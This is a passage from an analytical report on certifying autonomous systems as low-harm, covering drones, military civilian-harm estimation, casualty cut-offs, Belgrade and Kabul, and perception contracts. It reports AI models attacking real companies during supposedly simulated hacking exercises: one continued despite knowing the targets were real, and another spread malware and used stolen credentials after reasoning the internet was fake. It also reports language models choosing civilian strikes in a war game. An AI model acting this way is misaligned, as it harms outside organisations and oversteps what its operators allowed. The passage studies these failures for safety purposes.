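Reviewers of the whole system can also look for patterns that no single action would reveal. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department recorded occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with one of the highest rates of emergency calls in the country. Reviewers could see that the risk was falling so heavily on one community, which a certificate for one journey could not show, and could keep the vehicles out of the district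 until they had more evidence.

Certifying the whole system also makes it clearer who is responsible for an accident. A safety case records the claims, the evidence and the reasons for accepting the risk, so investigators can find out which claim was false and who relied on it. When a gate approves thousands of actions a day, it may be unclear whether to blame its designer, the supplier of its data or the operator who set its threshold. However, a safety case doesn't make those responsible pay, which is why Cummings wants to end the manufacturers' indemnity.

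Reviewers who certify a system before it is used cannot know the conditions at the moment it acts. A robot that is safe enough on average may be far more dangerous on a day when a school class visits the office. The reviewers could exclude school visits from the operating conditions, but somebody would have to remember to switch off the robot during visits. A certificate for each trip could take the visit into account automatically if the robot had access to the office calendar.

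A safety case can include a check before each action as one of its safeguards. Cummings imagines a future weapon that detects a child in the last seconds of an attack and diverts to a less harmful place. Before certifying it, reviewers would need evidence of how often it fails to detect a child and how often the diversion endangers someone else.

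## Military casualty limits, and the view that no number can authorise a strike

Armed forces already estimate how many civilians a planned strike would harm, and if the estimate is above a set number, the decision can go to someone more senior. Like a certificate of low harm, this procedure has a defined outcome, a method and a limit, but its purpose is to help a commander decide whether to accept civilian casualties, including casualties that are almost certain.

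### How United States forces estimate civilian harm

The most detailed public account is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), though the trade publication Defense Daily reports that commanders now use a later, classified edition. The 2015 edition requires planners to answer five questions before a strike. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected sites within range of the weapon? Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties do they expect? Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must a higher level of command decide?

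Analysts work through up to five levels. The first four use a "collateral effects radius", the distance at which the danger from the weapon falls to a set limit, with an allowance for inaccuracy. If no civilians or protected objects are within that distance, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. If the estimate is "high", analysts move to the next level, where further restrictions on the strike shrink the danger area.

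| Level | What the analyst considers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | The target's identity, and everything within a radius that covers any non-nuclear explosive weapon in the US inventory | Under 10% chance of serious wounds |
| 2. General | Precision-guided weapons as a group | The same |
| 3. Weaponeering | Particular guided bombs, unguided bombs or artillery | The same |
| 4. Refined | A warhead that explodes inside the target building or underground | Under 1% structural damage to nearby buildings |
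| 5. Casualty | The expected number of civilian casualties, given the population density | Set for each operation |

In an illustrative case, the target is a missile launcher 80 metres from a block of flats. The weapon lands within 6 metres of its aim point 90 percent of the time, and the target is within 8 metres of its recorded position 90 percent of the time. The method combines the two errors as √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. If dangerous fragments travel 90 metres and the analyst simply adds the combined error, the hazard radius is 100 metres. The flats are within it, so the estimate is high. A smaller bomb with a fragment range of 50 metres reduces the radius to 60 metres, which leaves the flats outside it and makes the estimate low.

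A low estimate is still much weaker than a certificate of low harm. The 10 percent limit applies to one person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground. If ten people stood just outside the radius, each with an independent 9 percent chance of a serious wound, the chance that at least one would be seriously wounded would be about 61 percent.

The method also leaves out several causes of harm. It assumes that the weapon works as designed, and it ignores secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank catching fire. It doesn't count people whose presence planners cannot predict, such as someone walking down the street. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. If planners mistake a family's home for a command post, the calculation includes the neighbours but not the family, because the planners believe the people inside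 are the enemy.

An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), warns commanders that the estimate is "not an exact science" and does not predict what will happen. Analysts must tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce harm. Estimates can quickly go out of date, and the images behind them should normally be no more than 90 days old. These rules resemble the requirements for a certificate, but the estimate alone should not delay an urgent strike. The French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly presents the estimate as an aid to decisions rather than a restriction on them.

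### The casualty cut-off value

In US practice, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a higher authority. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the president or the secretary of defense sets the thresholds for each operation and decides who may approve what.

Militaries usually keep their casualty limits secret. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) takes two limits from a 2014 study by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who drew on leaked documents and testimony. *Lancelot in the Sky* (Adams, 2017) gives a third. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported figures for Gaza in *+972 Magazine* in 2024, citing unnamed Israeli military sources. The Israeli military responded that it assesses each target individually.

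| Operation | Expected civilian deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 | McNeal |
| Urban strikes in Afghanistan, 2008 | 35 | McNeal |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | 1 | Adams |
| Gaza, for a junior Hamas member | 15 to 20 | Abraham |

The values differ by place, period and mission, so Drinkall warns against reading them as evidence that moral principles have changed. A higher authority can approve a strike above the value, and a strike below it can still be unlawful if it would achieve almost nothing.

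A limit on expected deaths is not a limit on the probability of harm. One strike might be certain to kill 10 civilians, while another has a 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 and otherwise kills nobody. Both have an expected toll of 10, so a cut-off of 30 treats them alike. If N is the number of civilian deaths, then

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ expected value of N

The expected number of deaths puts a useful limit on the probability of killing anyone only when it is below 1. Even under the strictest cut-off in the table, a commander could approve a strike with a 90 percent chance of killing the one civilian nearby, because the expected toll is 0.9 deaths. To guarantee a probability of death below the delivery drone's threshold of 0.0001, the cut-off would have to be 0.0001 expected deaths.

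The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski, then director of Human Rights Watch's Washington office, told Defense Daily in 2021 that such a value was critical because it forced commanders to discuss which civilian casualties were acceptable. The Pentagon said its estimation process was rigorous and that it regularly updated the method.

Larry Lewis, an analyst who has studied civilian casualties, told Defense Daily that actual damage differed from predictions and that the Pentagon needed statistics on those differences to calibrate its tools. An apparent lack of such comparisons had reduced confidence in the old cut-off value. Without them, a commander who sees an estimate of 5 deaths cannot know whether similar strikes usually killed 5 people or 15.

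### Arkin's ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes an early proposal for software that would apply the laws of war before a weapon fired. The software, called the governor, sits between the program that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.

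The governor receives the proposed attack, sensor data, information about the mission and the surroundings, and constraints from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It turns the evidence into logical statements, such as "the target is in a cemetery", and then makes three checks in order:

1. If any rule prohibits the attack, the governor blocks it.
2. If no order or other obligation calls for the attack, the governor blocks it.
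3. If the attack passes both checks, the governor searches for a weapon, an aiming pattern and a release position that would achieve the military purpose without unacceptable collateral damage. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

The researchers tested a prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one case, the aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked a strike because a rule protected the site. The simulator supplied the facts about the targets and their surroundings, so the test showed that the logic worked but not that a real aircraft could recognise a cemetery or a civilian.

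The governor withholds force unless the attack passes every check, so its default is closer to a certificate's than to the US method's. But the third check can permit an attack that is likely to harm civilians if the military need is great enough. The software must therefore weigh that need against the harm, and opponents of autonomous weapons argue that no program can do this properly.

### Why opponents reject a number as authority

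The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, begins by explaining how these weapons work. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape of a military vehicle. The user doesn't choose the specific target and cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

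The legal rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as those of damaging a city's critical infrastructure. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the time and place of the strike. For example, destroying an enemy radar may be valuable just before an air raid and nearly pointless after it. Even if the expected harm is two civilian deaths at either time, the strike may be lawful before the raid and unlawful after it.

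Since people have to make this judgement before activation, the ICRC would require them to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must allow for all relevant changes they could reasonably foresee. This requirement is stricter than a limit on the average number of deaths. Suppose a weapon will hunt for a tank for an hour, with a 99 percent chance of finding one in an empty field and a 1 percent chance of finding one beside a market, where a strike would kill 40 people. The average toll is 0.4 deaths, which is below the lowest cut-off in the table. But if the strike beside the market is foreseeable and would be excessive, the user may not activate the weapon.

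The user must also be sure that the target is lawful. A lorry might carry soldiers in the morning and a fleeing family in the afternoon. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor like one preparing to fire. A civilian who steals weapons from a base keeps legal protection if the motive is personal gain, but loses it during the theft if the motive is to help the enemy. The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce such judgements to numerical values in a target profile.

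The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, which means considering the alternatives to a strike as well as the strike itself. If another weapon would let the attacker warn civilians or call off the attack at the last moment, the law may require its use. A certificate that the planned strike carries little risk would not show that the attacker had met this duty.

The ICRC also considers swarms of weapons whose members interact in ways their designers didn't plan. Users could describe such a swarm's behaviour only with probability distributions, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could then foresee its effects well enough to limit them as the law requires. This doubt directly challenges certificates of low harm, since a probability may be the best prediction available.

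The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit the area they operate in, how long they operate and how many strikes they make, and would require effective human supervision.

Human Rights Watch makes a similar argument about proportionality in *Losing Humanity* (2012). The legal test is what a reasonable commander would do, and the organisation argues that programmers could not prepare a machine for the endless variety of situations it might face. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), it adds that a machine which kills on the basis of sensor data treats people as data points and so violates their dignity. A better estimate of harm could weaken the objection about proportionality but would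 not affect the one about dignity.

### The reply that the law judges reasonable expectations

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two specialists in the law of war, argue in "Out of the Loop" (2013) that autonomous weapons could be lawful. They point out that the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect with the information they had, not by what happened afterwards. Militaries already use a systematic method to estimate civilian harm, and Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason in principle why a machine could not apply it.

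They conceded that judging military advantage is harder, and doubted that machines would soon do it well. They suggested that people could set the limits in advance. A commander might allow very little civilian harm for an attack on a lone tank, for example, and lower the limit if the tank became less important. The machine would then apply a human judgement instead of making its own. Mary Cummings's proposal for meaningful human certification similarly moves judgement to an earlier stage.

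Later defenders have stressed possible benefits to civilians. In *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks, the United States argued that automation could make commanders more aware of nearby civilians and improve estimates of a strike's effects. A machine might detect someone a tired analyst would miss, and it doesn't have to fire first to protect itself.

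Like the other side, the ICRC judges proportionality by what was reasonably foreseeable before the attack. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a user can foresee. A user can have well-founded expectations about every likely target when activating a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not when releasing one over a city for a day. A casualty limit also depends on foresight. If it is set at dawn and the enemy retreats by noon, destroying the tank may no longer justify the harm that the limit still permits, and the commander may have no way to update the weapon.

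To find out whether machines estimate harm better than people do, researchers would need to compare both sets of predictions with the actual results of the same strikes, using the kind of statistics that Lewis wants the Pentagon to collect. Even if the machines' predictions were clearly more accurate, that would not show that machines can determine how much harm an objective justifies.

### Language models in a simulated war

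Drinkall ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 with each of three language models, to test which targets the models choose and how much civilian harm those choices imply. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, and each country could choose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The actions ranged from diplomacy to strikes on five kinds of military target, five kinds of civilian target and five "dual-use" targets, such as bridges, which serve both civilians and the military.

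Every strike on a civilian or dual-use target had a fixed casualty value, which was the average death toll of three past attacks of the same kind. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, a port as 19, a railway station as 30, an airport as 64 and a hospital as 210. Military targets had no casualty value, so the harm scores leave out civilians who would die in strikes on them.

| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian-target strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
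|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The differences in dual-use strikes were not statistically significant. For civilian strikes per run, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was clear. Across all models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

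Drinkall didn't give the models a casualty limit or test whether they would obey one, so the scores cannot show whether a gate with a cut-off would have worked. They do illustrate how an average can hide attacks on civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1's average value was 28.4, just below the cut-off of 30 reported for Iraq, yet about two thirds of its runs included such an attack. A cut-off of 30 applied to each strike would have caught all of those attacks, because every civilian target had a value of at least 64. But it would pass a strike on a small clinic with an expected toll of 5, even though deliberately attacking a civilian target is unlawful whatever the toll. Arkin's governor avoids this mistake, at least in principle, by checking the prohibitions before it estimates the damage.

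No human players faced the same choices, so the results do not show that machines are worse than people. Half of the available actions involved force, which may have encouraged attacks. Drinkall also cautions that the casualty values are rough and useful only for comparing models. The models were general-purpose products from 2024 and 2025, and a system built for military use might behave differently.

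### Necessary without being sufficient

Both sides accept that somebody must estimate civilian harm before an attack. The ICRC allows machines to do technical tasks as long as people judge whether the results are good enough and whether the attack is lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher rely on people to set the limits that a machine would apply. Under either position, a certificate of low harm could be one of the conditions that an autonomous weapon must meet before a strike, but not the only one.

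Current law doesn't require a certificate that harm to bystanders is unlikely, since it permits some attacks that are expected to kill civilians. The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians would come closer to requiring one, because the user would need good evidence that no civilians were there.

Even then, the certificate would not establish that the target was lawful or that no safer option was available. It would also not bound the risk to wounded or surrendering soldiers unless its harm event included them. A person would still have to judge these matters, and a later section considers how much a brief human approval adds. Those who object on grounds of dignity could accept a high probability of harm as a reason to hold fire, but they hold that no probability, however low, can authorise a strike.

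## Whether the information behind a certificate is good enough

All of these views rely on information about the world. The information doesn't have to be perfect. The delivery drone's calculation, for example, already allows for a detector that misses 5 percent of people. But a certificate can permit a harmful action when an error is larger than the calculation allows for, or when nobody thought to include it.

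Five faults can cause this, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Fault | How it could arise in the yard | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Error in measurement | The detector misses a person in plain view | A tested limit on the error |
| Stale data | Someone comes out of the house after the reading | An expiry time |
| Missing data | The camera cannot see behind the shed | Treating the unseen area as possibly occupied |
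| Shared error | A tree hides the same person from both looks | A source that fails for different reasons |
| False premise about the setting | The drone takes the yard for a training field where all the figures are dummies | Evidence about the setting from outside the task |

### A second look at the yard

One clear reading left the risk of injury at 0.00011, just above the threshold of 0.0001, so the drone looks again. Of the original 100,000 yards, 2,000 are occupied, and the first look misses the people in 100 of them. If the second look errs independently, it misses 5 percent of those, which leaves 5. Both looks report "clear" in 79,380 of the empty yards. The risk is then

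P(injury | two clear readings) = 0.1 × (0.02 × 0.05²) / (0.02 × 0.05² + 0.98 × 0.90²) ≈ 0.000006

Now suppose the detector misses people only when a tree hides them, and the tree hides them from both looks. All 100 occupied yards then pass both looks. The second look still gives false alarms in some empty yards, so 79,480 yards remain, and a landing injures someone in 10 of them, a risk of about 0.00013. The second look slightly raises the risk per landing because it turns the drone away only from empty yards. A certificate that treated the readings as independent would understate the risk by a factor of twenty.

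Even a small error shared between readings limits how much further readings can lower the risk. If a tree hides one person in 100 and the other misses are independent, two clear readings leave a risk of about 0.000029, and a third lowers it only to 0.000028.

### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) describes several faults that reinforced one another, although Mary Cummings cites the bombing as a case of people entering the wrong target location.

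The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away. An intelligence officer had its street address but not its coordinates, and estimated them with a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position. None of the three maps the officer used showed the headquarters or the embassy's current location. The target file contained no warning about this measurement error, so later reviewers took the estimate for a fact.

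Analysts then searched for protected sites near the coordinates. The search found nothing because every database that listed the embassy still had the address it left in 1996, about four miles away. Military reviewers compared the target's coordinates with those an analyst had entered in a database, and the two matched because both contained the same error. The CIA itself called this process circular.

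The correct address was available. American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 report gave its location, but nobody had entered it in the databases or consulted the people who knew it. The CIA explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so other places got little attention. That is a serious weakness for any certificate of low harm, because the certificate depends on information about people and places that nobody intends to hit.

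### Kabul, 2021

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed as many as 10 civilians, including up to seven children. The strike team watched a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours before firing a missile at it (U.S. Central Command, 2021), so stale data played little part. The car probably had no connection with the Islamic State group that the team was looking for.

Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. In the 36 hours before the strike, the team received more than 60 reports of further threats, and a white Corolla came up repeatedly. One such car stopped at a compound that intelligence linked to the group. The team later watched men load it with what appeared to be explosives. Investigators later concluded that a propane tank most likely caused the large fireball after the strike, which had also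 seemed to confirm that the car carried a bomb.

The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that confirmation bias had affected the analysts' judgement. In one of his examples, reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the driver, an aid worker, received a computer bag, and the airport attackers had also used one. According to Janes, Said had "no reason to question the intelligence" itself, but thought the mistake was connecting it with that house and that car.

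Bayes' rule shows why eight hours of observation could add so little. A bag counts as evidence against a driver only if an attacker is more likely than an aid worker to carry one. If both are equally likely, the probability that the driver is an attacker stays the same, however many bags appear. The threat reports could all have been accurate without making this car more suspicious than other white Corollas.

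The team also believed that no civilians were nearby. According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. The information was available and recent, so this failure resembles a detector missing a person who is in view.

Said warned against applying his findings to other kinds of drone strike, because the team behind the Kabul strike had unusually little time. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* responds that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole programme. Outsiders can do little to settle the dispute because his full report is classified.

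### Real targets in a simulated exercise

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes AI models that attacked real organisations during what were meant to be simulated "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer on a network and find a hidden piece of information. Unlike the people in Belgrade and Kabul, who knew that they were attacking something real, the models had been told in Anthropic's prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environments. Neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed its records in July 2026.

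The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did | How it judged the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but continued; in two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise |
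| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to get into a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Early in the run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then took it as evidence of a simulation that it did not recognise the authorities vouching for the security of its connections and that the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. When automated scanners began installing the package, it treated them as part of the exercise too.

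The claim in the prompt that the network was sealed and the staff's belief that it was sealed came from the same misunderstanding, so they were not independent evidence. Asking the model where it was would have added little, because its answer depended on the prompt. Independent evidence could have come from, for example, trying to reach the internet from the machines before the exercise began.

The same fault would make the drone's detector irrelevant. A drone that mistakes a yard for a training field will land beside anyone it sees, because it assumes they are a dummy and cannot be hurt. If landing in an occupied yard injures someone with probability 0.1, the risk stays within the threshold only if the drone is wrong less than once in every 1,000 times it concludes that it is over a training field, no matter how good its camera is.

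An average can also understate the risk in some runs. The attacks occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, which is below a threshold of one in 10,000. The rate must have been higher among runs with an open connection, but Anthropic did not say how many such runs there were.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, though it says Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever it believed about its environment. This is the company's own account. At the time of publication, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI systems.

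### Sources, ages and expiry times

After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA concluded that a proposal to strike an urban target should state the level of confidence in the target's location and the evidence for it. A certificate can do the same for every input by recording who or what supplied it, how and when. The verifier can then count two inputs with the same origin as one.

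The information's age should be counted from the original observation, because a later approval may add no new information. On 28 February 2026, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 165 people. Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces probably responsible and attributed the strike to outdated intelligence. A letter from Senator Kaine's office, citing public reporting, says that an analyst questioned the data in 2019 but that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. If that is right, the file could have looked current even though the observation behind it was years old. The missile was a Tomahawk, which Cummings considers certifiable against fixed, well-mapped buildings, but its precision could not make up for an outdated record of what the building was.

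Engineers can sometimes calculate an expiry time. Suppose someone walks into an empty yard once every two hours on average. Each second after a clear reading, the probability that someone has arrived rises by 1/7,200, and the risk of injury rises by a tenth of that, or about 0.000014. After two independent clear readings, the risk starts at 0.000006, so it reaches the threshold of 0.0001 in a little under seven seconds. The drone must have landed and stopped its rotors by then. If it needs longer, it has to keep checking the yard as it descends.

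Independent sources help most when they would fail for different reasons. Moving the drone to look behind the tree is more useful than taking another picture from the same place. After Belgrade, the CIA planned to ask other governments where their facilities were, which would give it information from outside its own databases.

Another safeguard is a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs, such as images unlike those used to train the detector. The drift alarms used with calibrated thresholds similarly detect changes during a run. Such a monitor is useful only if the system responds cautiously to what it detects. Mythos 5 noticed something unfamiliar about its connections but treated this as a reason to continue. The observation would have served as a safeguard if a rule had required Mythos 5 to stop and check with the operators.

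### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois have developed a way to prove safety for vehicles that steer by camera, even though the vehicles' readings are imperfect. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares the method to driving with an unreliable speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, the driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 miles per hour below the limit.

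A perception contract states how far the readings may be from the truth. For each true state of the vehicle, x (its position and heading, for example), it gives a set of permitted readings, M(x). It must meet two conditions:

1. Conformance: within the stated conditions, such as a range of light or weather, the actual reading always falls in M(x).
2. Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever readings in M(x) it receives.

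Together, these conditions guarantee safety. Engineers can prove the second from equations for the vehicle and its controls, but they need tests for the first, which concerns how a neural network responds to fog or glare.

Suppose the drone must stay at least 5 metres from anyone, and in daylight its distance estimates are off by at most 2 metres. It is safe if it acts only on estimates of 7 metres or more. If fog raises the possible error to 6 metres, the drone needs an estimate of at least 11 metres, and in a small yard it may have to abstain.

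The analysis itself can determine the range of approved conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a simulated aircraft landing by camera under varying brightness and sun angles. An algorithm builds a contract from sampled readings, then calculates where the aircraft could go if its readings stay within that contract. If the aircraft could leave the safe corridor, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions with large errors and tries again. After 12 rounds, it had excluded most very dim or very bright conditions, as well as a region of fairly normal light in which glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the software to find its reference points.

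They then ran a simulated landing system and a simulated racing drone inside and outside the approved conditions:

| System | Failures in approved conditions | Failures outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Landing aircraft | 0 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Racing drone | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

This is good evidence that the algorithm drew the boundary in roughly the right place, but it does not establish a very low probability of harm. The proof requires every reading to stay within the contract, but only 92.4 percent of the sampled readings stayed within it for the aircraft, and 72.4 percent for the drone. If nothing more is known about the effect of a bad reading, the aircraft's risk from a single reading could be as high as 0.076, which is 760 times the yard's threshold. The true risk is probably much lower, since one bad reading seldom causes a crash, but the proof does not show this. Li and colleagues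 also note that the guarantee makes sense only if the conditions in use have the same distribution as those sampled for the contract.

In early 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method as a way to land a drone on an aircraft carrier, and that Boeing planned to use it to land an experimental aeroplane. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing told the magazine that one of the biggest challenges would be finding out what the engineers did not know.

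### How well systems report their own uncertainty

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a moving vehicle does not know. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead starts from each reading and estimates how wrong it might be, so the controller can allow for the error as it acts.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a similar idea on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which can give a range of answers instead of one, to list the states the car might actually be in, given each reading. The car then acted as if it were in the riskiest of those states. The method is provably safe if the list always includes the true state.

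The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather. The car was safe in all of them when it had perfect information, but when it relied on its own camera software, it was safe in the nine with clear skies and failed in all 45 with rain or fog. Allowing for uncertainty made 33 of those 45 safe, and these corrected runs took only 2.8 percent longer on average than runs with perfect information.

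In the other 12 scenarios, the car still crashed or left its lane. The researchers examined the logs and found that the true state had sometimes been missing from the list. On separate test data, the list had included the true state 91.2 percent of the time. As in the exploding-bandit tests, a good overall record can hide the failures that matter most. A journey uses many readings, and a few bad ones at the wrong moment can cause a collision.

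The experiment also shows that ordinary confidence scores give no warning about objects the detector misses. In bad weather, the object detector gave a nearby car a lower score, which is useful, but in another scene it did not detect the car and so produced no score for it. The two vision models date from 2018 and 2023, and newer ones may do better, but any detector that scores only the objects it finds has this limitation.

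The July 2026 incidents are a warning about language models, though Anthropic cautions that they were not a controlled comparison. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its surroundings and continued anyway, while Mythos 5 suspected the truth but later reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. The newest of the three models stopped only after it had broken into a company's system. The incidents show that a correct statement of uncertainty early in a run cannot protect anyone if the model later dismisses it.

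### What each view does with a bad input

A proof that assumes a sealed network can still be valid when the network is open and the attack reaches a real company. A perception contract makes a proof less fragile by replacing an exact reading with a range, but it doesn't protect against errors outside that range or settings the model leaves out.

The cautious Bayesian approach can treat the setting as uncertain. Suppose a guardrail assigns a probability of 0.99 to the theory that an exercise is sealed and 0.01 to the theory that it is connected to the internet, and that an attack would certainly cause harm if the exercise is connected and no harm if it is sealed. The average risk is 0.01. The cautious bound is 1 as long as the guardrail keeps the second theory, so the guardrail blocks the attack. It would also block legitimate exercises until the operators supplied strong evidence that the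 network was sealed. Marking the prompt's statement about the setting as a claim, as in Scientist AI, would keep the guardrail from treating it as that evidence.

A calibrated threshold can tolerate inaccurate readings, and even shared errors, if these are as likely in the next case as in the recorded ones and the records label the harm correctly. It fails when the fault is absent from the records. For example, if every recorded exercise took place on a sealed network, the records would contain no harm to outsiders, and calibration could set a threshold that allowed every attack.

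Certifying the whole system would make the sealed network an operating condition, so engineers would have to check that the network is sealed. Anthropic lists careful validation of every route to the internet and real-time monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Monitoring matters because somebody may change the configuration after the engineers check it.

Opponents of autonomous weapons can point to Kabul as evidence that identifying a lawful target takes more than matching observations to a profile. However, people made the judgement in Kabul and also prepared and reviewed the target in Belgrade. An autonomous weapon relying on the same databases would have had no better information about where the embassy was.

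### Testing the information

To test a certificate's inputs, someone has to check them independently, for example by walking through a yard after the drone has reported it clear. Tests should concentrate on conditions in which errors are likely to cause harm, such as fog.

Testers can also introduce faults deliberately. They could put an outdated address in a copy of a database, or connect a supposedly sealed network to a harmless imitation of the internet, and measure how often the system abstains. If it approves just as many dangerous actions as before, its safeguards do not protect against that fault.

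Testers could place a dummy in each of 2,000 yards, sometimes under a tree, and have the drone's detector look at each yard twice. Both looks should miss the dummy in about 5 yards if their errors are independent, and in about 100 if they share all their errors. A test of this size would easily distinguish the two cases, but only if the yards contain the kinds of obstacle that the drone will encounter in use.

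## How small a probability the evidence can support

Shared errors in a detector show up quickly because they happen dozens of times in a few thousand looks, but injuries are much rarer. A drone with a 0.0005 chance of injuring someone on each landing, five times the threshold of 0.0001, would still have a 37 percent chance of completing 2,000 landings without injuring anyone. So even when every input to a certificate is accurate, someone still has to show that harm is as rare as the threshold requires.

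### Trials without harm

The simplest evidence is a long run of trials in which nothing goes wrong. If each trial causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n trials all pass without harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To rule out a probability of p or more with confidence 1 − δ, testers need this chance to be at most δ. Otherwise a system that exceeds the limit could too easily pass by luck. Setting the two equal gives

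n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so showing that the probability of harm is at most one in a million takes about 3 million trials without harm. A system exactly at that limit would cause three harms on average in that many trials.

| Limit | Trials without harm, for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| One injury in 10,000 drone landings | 30,000 landings |
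| One leak in a million tool calls | 3 million calls |
| One death in 92 million miles, the rate for US drivers in 2013 | 275 million miles |
| One death in a billion hours of driving | 3 billion hours, or 90 billion miles at 30 miles per hour |
| One failure in a billion ten-hour flights | 3 billion flights |

Extra confidence is cheap by comparison. Going from 95 to 99.9 percent raises the 3 million trials to 6.9 million, whereas a limit 1,000 times lower takes 1,000 times as many trials. A single harm during the test raises the 3 million to about 4.7 million. (Conformal calibration needs only about a third as many harmless cases, because its bound comes without a confidence level.)

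The rule requires trials that are independent and representative. A monitor that checks the same yard ten times a second does not produce ten independent trials a second. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) count each decision by a car's safety monitor, not each camera reading, as one trial. They acknowledge that successive decisions may still be dependent. Miles driven can also be unrepresentative, since a company could collect millions of them on empty roads.

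### Test miles and road deaths

The 275 million miles in the table come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a widely cited RAND Corporation study. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Some of the other claims they considered would take hundreds of billions of miles to test. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

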